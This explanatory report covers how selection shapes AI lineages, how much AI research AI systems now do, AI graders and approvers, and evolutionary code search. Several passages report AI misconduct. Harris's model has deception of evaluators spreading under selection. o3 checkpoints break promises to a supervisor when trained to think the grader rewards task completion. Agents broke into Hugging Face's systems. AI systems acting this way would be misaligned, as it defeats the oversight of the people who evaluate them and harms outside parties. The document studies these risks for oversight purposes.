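The natural units for judging whether selection is overtaking design are the models, agents and agent templates that people and programs copy or discard after training. Weighting these units by their share of downloads or by their share of conversations could give selection terms with opposite signs, because a company may serve millions of conversations from one set of model weights while thousands of downloaded copies of another model sit unused. Weighting by conversations seems better for estimating harm to users, and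 weighting by copies seems better for estimating how hard a trait would be to remove.

Parents and offspring also have to take the same test. If the evaluator, here the model that scores flattery, is updated between generations, a change in its standards will look like a change in the chatbots. Soubki and his co-authors had a related problem when they tracked features inside a model, because training can alter how the model represents a feature. They avoided it by freezing the layers they measured, which they acknowledge may be impractical in real training runs.

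### When AIs design their successors

The Price equation describes change that has already happened. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models where such changes might lead over many generations if AI systems produce the variants.

Harris begins with what the geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Without mutation, mean fitness never falls, because when the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. In the chatbot example, the mean growth factor rises from 2 to 2.5 in one generation as the faster lineage takes over. The theorem gives little guidance about self-designing AIs, because a successor may differ so much from its parent that the transmission term outweighs the selection term.

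Harris therefore replaces small, random mutations with a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend on how it works. People do not control these probabilities, but they control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to a program's descendants. Because the process never returns to an earlier program, there is no reason to expect it to settle into a stable mix of types, as a biological population can.

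Long-run success in this model depends on the **lineage exponent**, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descent grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one unit of computing power that started with A has become 3 units, while one that started with B has become 512. The lineage exponents are 1 and 2. In symbols, if *Z*ₙ(*s*) is the total size of program *n*'s line after *s* generations, then

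$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

This limit does not always exist, and Harris uses upper and lower versions where it doesn't. A program's exponent can never exceed its parent's, because the child's line is part of the parent's. When the limits exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share, even if it flourishes for a while. Measuring growth over a single year could therefore miss the lineages that matter most, whose advantage is that they design good successors.

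Fitness does not necessarily rise over time. The simplest example is a tree with no branches, in which each program proposes exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last. People still decide how much computing power to provide, but they have no alternative successors to choose from. In the Price equation, all the change then comes from transmission, because there is no variance for selection to act on.

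Harris proves that fitness rises to its highest reachable level under two conditions. The first is that reachable fitness has an upper limit. The second, called "η-locking", is that every program has at least some fixed probability η (eta) of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more identical copies. However bad the new designs are, locked copies of the best program so far survive and keep multiplying. It is not enough for every program to have at least probability η of producing some successor as fit as itself, because average fitness can then swing up and down forever. Without the upper limit, a new program can be so successful that it outgrows all the locked copies, and most of its own successors may then be failures.

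To study deception, Harris gives each program two independently inherited characteristics, genuine capability and skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and assumes that fitness is the sum of their contributions. If capability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 2 more, only a program with the most of both can earn all 12. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population therefore approaches the highest reachable level of deception as well as of capability, even though people make every decision about resources.

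The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on whether deception raises or lowers fitness. If evaluators usually catch deception and cut off the programs responsible, as Boudry thinks laboratories already do, then deception lowers fitness and the same theorem implies selection for honesty. The assumption of independence is also questionable, because a more capable program would probably deceive better. Harris leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of code from different lines, and the ways AIs might adjust to how people behave. The last omission seems especially important for deception, since a system that can learn how its evaluators check for lies has an advantage that the model does not include.

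Harris tentatively advises capping fitness and basing it on objective, automatic tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. This addresses only the tendency to fool people. The payment rules in the arithmetic market were also entirely automatic, and accuracy still collapsed when tokens cost money.

### Losing control of variation or of resources

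Harris's model assigns two kinds of control to different parties. Whoever controls variation decides which new systems come into existence, and whoever controls resources decides which of them multiply. People can lose either kind of control while keeping the other.

If people lose control only over variation, they can still withhold computing power from a bad lineage, but they must choose among the designs AI systems propose. Their choices are also only as good as their ability to judge those designs, so deception can spread in the model even while people hold all the computing power.

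In the chatbot example, the developers controlled variation but not resources. They wrote every change and reduced flattery in both lineages, but the average still rose because prices, rankings and other companies' choices determined which lineage grew. To keep the average from rising in the first generation, they would have had to cut flattery by 0.05 instead of 0.02.

In an extreme form of what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, AI systems would both design their successors and allocate the computing power to run them. People would then directly control neither term of the Price equation. Their remaining influence would come from rules they had set earlier and from their ability to shut down the hardware.

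## How much AI research is done by AI systems

AI systems now write code for new models, launch experiments and monitor training runs. The more of this work they do, the fewer of the differences between one model and the next come directly from a person. The share of AI research done by AI systems is therefore an indicator of who controls variation, and AI companies have begun to publish figures that bear on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI may do nearly all of one activity and hardly any of another.

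### Four measures that people confuse

Claims about automated AI research usually rest on one of four measures:

- the share of new code that AI systems write
- the share of tasks that agents complete unaided, out of those people give them
- the share of researchers' time that AI replaces, for the same results
- the speed-up of overall progress, compared with what would have happened without AI's help

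Measures of how much AI research is done by AI systems can differ widely. Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, one stage after another: 20 days to choose an idea and design the experiments, 30 to write the code, 40 to run the experiments, and 10 to analyze the results. The researcher waits while the experiments run, so the project needs 60 days of human work. Now suppose agents write 90% of the code. The researcher writes the rest in 3 days and spends 7 directing and checking the agents, so coding takes 10 days instead of 30. Suppose also that agents finish 4 of the project's 20 separate tasks without help.

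| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code written by AI | 90% |
| Tasks completed unaided | 20% |
| Researcher time replaced | 33% |
| Speed-up of the project | 1.25 times |

The speed-up is small because the other stages take as long as before. In general, if one stage takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

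Here *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 3. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days, a speed-up of only 1.43. But the researcher could use the 20 days saved to start something else. With enough computing power for the extra experiments, the same staff could complete 1.5 times as many projects, though each would still take 80 days.

Estimating research progress from code output requires substantial assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged, on average, eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, Thomas Kwa tried to convert this into a research speed-up. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding and that the rest of their work had not become faster. In a standard economic model, eight times the code then makes a researcher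 √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Research also depends on computing power, so under one rough rule the overall speed-up is only about 1.8 times.

This calculation treats a line of AI-written code as equal to a line of earlier code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's rough central estimate, the same steps give a productivity gain of 2.1 and an overall speed-up of 1.5. Researchers may also write code that would not have been worth the effort before. Kwa still thought a researcher's productivity had probably more than doubled, but some colleagues at METR disagreed.

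### Fourteen ways to track automation

Because every measure misses something, Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. They propose fourteen metrics: five experimental, two based on surveys, three operational and four organisational. Some track how much research AI does, while others track whether people can still oversee it.

**Experimental metrics** come from controlled tests. The most familiar is AI performance on research tasks, which both companies and outside evaluators can measure. METR expresses the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder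 tasks with checkable answers.

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Choosing a research direction is probably more like designing an evaluation than like fixing a bug, so a long time horizon does not mean that AI can do every part of AI research.

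A second experimental metric compares people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February, METR (2026) explained that a later round was hard to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more by then, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

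Another metric tracks how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same score. It measures progress directly, but doesn't show whether the improvement came from AI, human ideas or better data. The last two experimental metrics concern oversight. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage research and count how often its safeguards detect the sabotage, and it can test how often models cheat or deceive without such instructions. Both tests may fail to reflect real work, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

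**Survey metrics** are easier to collect, because a company can ask its researchers how much time AI saves them, but people are poor judges of this. Developers in METR's early trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. It found that the survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

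Surveys can at least separate speed from value, as METR (2026) tried to do in its own survey that month. AI may let someone make a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the gain is small if nobody needed the chart. OpenAI instead gauged value by asking researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer shows how highly researchers regard the agents more than how much the agents contribute.

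The other survey metric covers high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Only the company can collect these answers, and staff might play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

**Operational metrics** come from everyday work, so companies would again have to collect them.

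- Software could record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to directing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation, but software cannot see someone thinking through a problem on a walk, and staff may object to the monitoring.
- Reviewers could examine a sample of AI-produced work, recording which items a person had checked, what defects they had and when anyone found them. Checks designed around human mistakes may miss the kinds that AI makes.
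- The company could count incidents in which AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. The count will be too low if some systems succeed in hiding it.

**Organisational metrics** cover staff, money and permissions. Outsiders can estimate some of them, for example by counting researchers on LinkedIn. A falling headcount could mean that AI is replacing people, but a stable or rising one does not rule out automation, because people can become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, until AI can also do the steps that still need a person. The amount of computing power a company uses to run models for its own staff is more direct evidence. Computing's share of research spending may also rise with automation, but it would also rise if a company trained larger models.

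The remaining organisational metric is a list of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. Together with the defect records, it is the most useful of the fourteen metrics for studying selection, because it can help show which changes reach a model without anyone looking at them. However, formal permissions may differ from practice. For example, a person who approves hundreds of changes a day is unlikely to have understood them all.

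### What the laboratories have found

OpenAI's clearest measure is the share of real research tasks that agents complete unaided, which is not among the fourteen metrics. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put this share at 23% in March and 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models.

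These figures are estimates. For its earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated method, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents are good at.

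The 46% also excludes the tasks that researchers kept for themselves. If they gave agents 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, for instance, agents would complete only about 14% of all such tasks unaided. OpenAI's September figures suggest that people keep the most consequential work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

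Measures of activity have grown much faster than success rates. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports from the company's usage data that by June the median researcher's agents and chatbots were generating more than 50 times as much text and code per month as in November 2025. Both figures count work whether or not it succeeds, so neither measures research output.

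Google DeepMind gave a more restrained account in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This combination looks much like the worked example.

Anthropic is the only one of the three for which an outside evaluator has published a detailed estimate of the speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is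 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% guess matters more than the doubling for judging who does the research, but it is also the part outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

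In April, Anthropic described AI's acceleration of its research as well short of a doubling. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

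The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made a doubling one of its warning thresholds. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

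### Why the accounts differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. OpenAI counts delegated tasks, Google DeepMind counts code changes, and METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns the pace of improvement. Agents could complete 46% of delegated tasks at a company where 88% of code changes need a human. People may delegate only part of the work, and a single instruction from a person could be enough for a change to count towards the 88%.

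Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are included. Companies use some of their best models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been one large jump and no lasting change of pace. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

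Even if AI progress has sped up, automated research may not be the cause. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. The timing suggests that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are the likely cause. A company that adopted this technique would make faster progress even if people did all its research. Google DeepMind similarly attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

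A laboratory's account can also depend on who gives it and when. In late November, less than two months after Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI could contribute a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed, or the pace could have changed between the two statements. But "a major factor" is not a measurement, and companies have reasons to overstate automation, which may attract investors and staff, or to understate it, which may ease pressure from regulators.

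More data may not settle the matter. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in January 2026 on a workshop about automated AI research. It found that experts could read the same evidence differently because they began with different assumptions about how research works. Someone who expects human judgment to remain a bottleneck will see the worked example in Google DeepMind's figures, while someone who expects AI to take over one stage after another will see an early point on a steep curve. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's private data and still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

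If judgment is a lasting bottleneck, researchers should spend a growing share of their time on planning and evaluation while the speed-up levels off. If AI is taking over those stages too, agents' share of planning should rise and the speed-up should keep growing. Records of how much time researchers spend on each stage would therefore be more informative than another figure for lines of code.

### People lose hold of variation first

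The figures suggest that AI is gaining influence over which variants are produced faster than over which ones survive. At OpenAI, agents write code and run experiments, and by mid-August they were working three times as many hours as the people who could stop them. But people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In July, for example, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

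Humans can lose control of variation even when agents do as they are told. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to raise a model's mathematics score. The agent tries 200 mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best score, which also makes the model more flattering. The researcher neither intended nor noticed the flattery. In the Price equation, the difference between the new model and its parent counts as transmission, and humans designed only part of that difference. The share of code that AI wrote does not indicate how large that part is. A better measure would be the share of changes to a model whose effects on its other traits nobody specified or checked.

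Checking agents' work becomes harder as they do more of it. With 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a researcher who spends two hours a day on review has to cover about 25 hours of agents' work in that time. AI can help review it, but people then depend on one AI system's judgment of another's work.

People can still reject candidates that they did not design. If a company also lets AI systems score the candidates and choose among them, people lose control over which ones survive as well. The share of code written by AI could stay at 90% throughout this change.

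## Who decides on training, release and retirement

People may write all of a model's code and still let an automatic score choose between versions. OpenAI's 46% figure for the share of delegated tasks that agents finish unaided therefore does not show who decides a model's future.

### Six decisions in a model's life

At least six kinds of decision affect which traits persist. In the table below, a checkpoint is a version of a model that developers save partway through training.

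| Decision | What an AI system can settle | What a person must know to overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Which documents a model learns from | What the filter removed, and how that changes behaviour |
| Scoring outputs in training | Which answers become more likely | What the high-scoring answers have in common |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Which version goes forward | How the rejected versions behaved |
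| Approving release | Whether a candidate passes its tests | What the tests leave out |
| Routing users | Which model answers a request | How another model would have answered |
| Retiring a model | Which model to shut down | Which traits would disappear with it |

Programs, some of them AI models, filter training data because no staff could review billions of documents by hand. In 2024 Hugging Face built the training set FineWeb-Edu by having a Llama model grade web pages for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a smaller classifier on those grades and used it to discard more than 90% of the text.

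Requests also arrive too often for people to route them. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, came with a router that sent each request to a faster model or to one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models and which answers they preferred. A router like this directly changes each model's share of conversations. If users prefer flattery, it could send more traffic to the more flattering model without anyone deciding that it should.

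People have more control over release and retirement, and they can also restrict work on a model before release. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. This human decision shifted computing power to other models. Over the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the difference.

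But AI systems produce some of the evidence behind these decisions. Anthropic's pre-release checks, for example, include automated audits in which one model probes the candidate and another scores the conversations. A model's traits can also influence the people who make the decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after protests from people who missed its warmer manner.

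### Models that grade other models

AI systems have gone furthest in scoring outputs during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the grader is itself a model.

Anthropic uses AI feedback to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's specification for these models, lists "several Claude models" among its authors, though both lead authors are people. According to the announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can help train future versions. One generation of Claude therefore helps select the answers the next will give.

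*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) shows how people and models can share the scoring. It trains agents to write research reports, using a rubric (a list of marking criteria) that software generates for each question. An AI judge marks every criterion from 0 to 4, and a weighted average gives the rubric score. The full reward for a report *y* is

$$R(y)=0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.2\,R_{\text{cite}}+0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

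The other three scores cover format, citation quality and use of the search tool. People chose the weights, but half the reward depends on how one model judges another's work against criteria that no person wrote.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a judge model on a strong model's scores, then using the judge's scores to train the model that writes reports. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a translation system in which the same model alternates between translating and judging. It also covers a method that trains a model together with the generator of its rubrics, so the criteria change as the model does.

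There are good reasons to grade this way. *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge model's biases. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), agents trained with a learned rubric generator scored higher than agents trained with general, human-written rubrics. But training applies the same grader over and over, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that this can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring.

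A model may also learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had not had safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

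The copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 87% of the time at a late one. Over the same period, the other copy's rate fell from 24% to 9%. Released models get safety training, so these rates are weak evidence of how they behave. But the direction of the changes suggests that whoever controls the grader has more influence over a model's traits than whoever writes down what the company wants.

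### Could anyone have chosen otherwise?

Counting the decisions that AI systems take would be a poor measure of lost control, since most are trivial and people may understand the important ones perfectly well. A better measure is the share of decisions, weighted by consequence, in which no human could have known enough to choose otherwise:

$$U=\frac{\sum_d c_d\,u_d}{\sum_d c_d}$$

Here *c*ₐ would be the consequence of a decision *d*, measured, for example, as the number of conversations it affects multiplied by how far the options differ in the trait under study. The value of *u* is 0 if someone could still have rejected the option, could see the alternatives, and had enough time and evidence to tell how they differed in that trait. Otherwise, *u* is 1.

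Suppose a developer records 100 decisions in a quarter. Ninety-five are minor and have a weight of 1 each, and in five of these nobody could have known enough. The other five have a weight of 20 each, and in three of them nobody had seen how the rejected option behaved. These eight decisions are 8% of the total by simple count, but with the weights, *U* is 65 out of 195, or 33%.

Only the developer has the records to calculate this, and it could lower the result by giving awkward decisions small weights. An outside auditor would therefore need to fix the weights in advance and check a sample of the decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching their survey on AI's part in high-stakes decisions to existing approval steps, such as the sign-off for a training run. The survey could also record which alternatives the approver saw and what they knew about each.

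### Approval without review

*U* still overstates people's role, because a reviewer who could have known enough may not have looked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has unusually good evidence of this. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

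A high approval rate could simply mean that nearly all the commands were safe, so the rate at which people override an AI system is ambiguous. Planted errors can help to resolve the ambiguity. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

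The two results also show that an override rate is not a detection rate. If users rejected only dangerous commands and caught 13.6% of them, a 3% rejection rate would mean that more than a fifth of all commands were dangerous. That is implausible, so most rejections probably had other causes.

Anthropic's AI classifier blocked 89% of the same planted commands, and in August the company made it the default approver for new sessions on several paid plans. The testers were not protecting their own work, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap. An AI approver seems better at catching dangerous commands than a person who has stopped reading them. This doesn't mean people are bad at every kind of review. When Claude presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time, perhaps because plans come up less often and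 are easier to judge.

A developer could run similar tests on the choice of models. Auditors would submit a candidate that flatters users twice as often as the specification allows, attach an AI recommendation to release it, and block its release whatever the reviewers decide. If reviewers approve 95% of ordinary candidates and 90% of the faulty ones, their approval is nearly useless as a check on flattery. Auditors could also measure how far reviewers defer to AI by showing the same candidate to some with the recommendation and to others without it. Companies make few major releases, so most of these trials would have to use reconstructions of past decisions, and reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual.

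### What AI systems pick

Replacing human decision-makers with AI matters more if the two would choose differently. In a 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

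Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. Across all three kinds of text, models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general leaning would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a 5-point difference but could easily have missed a 3-point one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

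Other studies mostly agree that models favour machine-written text, but differ on whether they favour their own:

- *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent human ones, and that larger models did so more strongly.
- In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers, which tended to have shorter sentences and longer words.
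- Human readers in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories.
- *The human-authorship halo* (2025) is an exception. Models judging literary style chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time when neither passage had a label, and 64.1% of the time when the AI passage carried a human label.

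The last result suggests that the preference depends on the task, and that a label can influence the choice more than the text does. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the options alone determined a median of 40% of the choices.

There is less evidence about which tools and models agents choose freely than about which text they choose. If order affects those choices too, a tool could spread just because a directory lists it first. An experimenter could test this by offering agents several equally capable tools, shuffling their names, descriptions and order, and counting how often agents choose each one.

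Small preferences can have large effects if they persist. Suppose two equally good lineages start with equal shares, and in each round AI choosers give one of them 53 new copies for every 47 they would give a rival of the same size. After ten rounds, the favoured lineage has about 3.3 times as many members as the other ((53/47)¹⁰), or 77% of the total. Nobody set this preference as a criterion, and Laurito's experiment could have missed a bias of that size.

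A style that all models favour would spread across every lineage, whereas a preference for their own relatives would further benefit the lineage that already does most of the choosing. Żatuchin's result suggests that models share a taste in style, though some of the studies he reviews found that judges scored models from their own family 3 to 12 points higher.

### When a human rule stops being a human decision

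When the rules are simple, the people who wrote the reward formula, picked the grader and approved the release rule still make the decisions. If a company releases only models that refuse 99% of requests for malware, the program that applies the rule only carries out the company's decision. The same can be true of an AI classifier, as long as its owner knows which errors it makes and can adjust it.

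The reply is much weaker for a rule such as "keep whichever version the grader scores highest", because the rule names no trait. One way to test whether the people who wrote the rule intended its effect on a trait such as flattery is to show them pairs of candidates before the grader runs, and ask them to predict which one will score higher and how selecting it will affect flattery. If they do no better than guessing, they control the procedure but did not choose its effect on flattery. If the criteria change during training, the test has to be repeated, because predictions that were correct under the old criteria may be wrong under the new ones.

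The people who wrote the rule can still replace it, but only if something alerts them to a problem. A grader that descends from the same lineage as the candidates may share their faults, in which case its scores won't reveal them. People need evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as scores from a human panel that regularly re-marks a random sample of answers without seeing the AI scores.

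## Evolutionary search in building models and software

The rule "keep whichever version the grader scores highest" has the most influence when a program applies it hundreds of times in a row and nobody looks at the versions in between, as can happen in evolutionary search. Programmers have used this method since the 1960s, but older systems changed code more or less at random, which usually broke it. Language models can propose sensible changes, so a much larger share of the variants is now worth testing.

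### How a search works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind, which improves computer programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, an engineer starts by supplying instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which here is code that scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

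1. It picks a parent from its archive, a database of earlier programs and their scores.
2. Language models propose changes to the parent. A fast Gemini model tries many ideas, and a stronger one contributes fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program works and ranks high enough, AlphaEvolve adds it to the archive. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the database deletes some programs when it is full, based on measures such as score and diversity.

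A run may go through hundreds or thousands of these cycles. AlphaEvolve divides its archive into "islands" that evolve largely separately, so that one early success doesn't take over.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied a similar loop to agents that write code. The name refers to a theoretical machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead. It starts with a single coding agent, and in each round a parent agent reads the logs of its own test results, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code. The edits change the tools and working routines around the agent's language model, but not the model itself.

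The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. Selection happens when the system chooses parents from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. This helped on one benchmark, where the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

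### What the first systems achieved

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs. The winning program took 15 successive changes. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution for about 75% of them and beat it for 20%.

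Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its agents' score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software bugs. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came entirely from changes to the code around the model, though the final scores are low by today's standards. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

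### The searches of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents but not the procedure for choosing what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Their agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance, and these additions still helped when the researchers moved them to a different kind of task. The researchers do not claim to have shown that improvement speeds itself up.

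The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform instead of by their own scores. The lineage exponent in Harris's model similarly credits a program with the success of its whole line.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve code for AI research tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. A rewrite replaces the current best version only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

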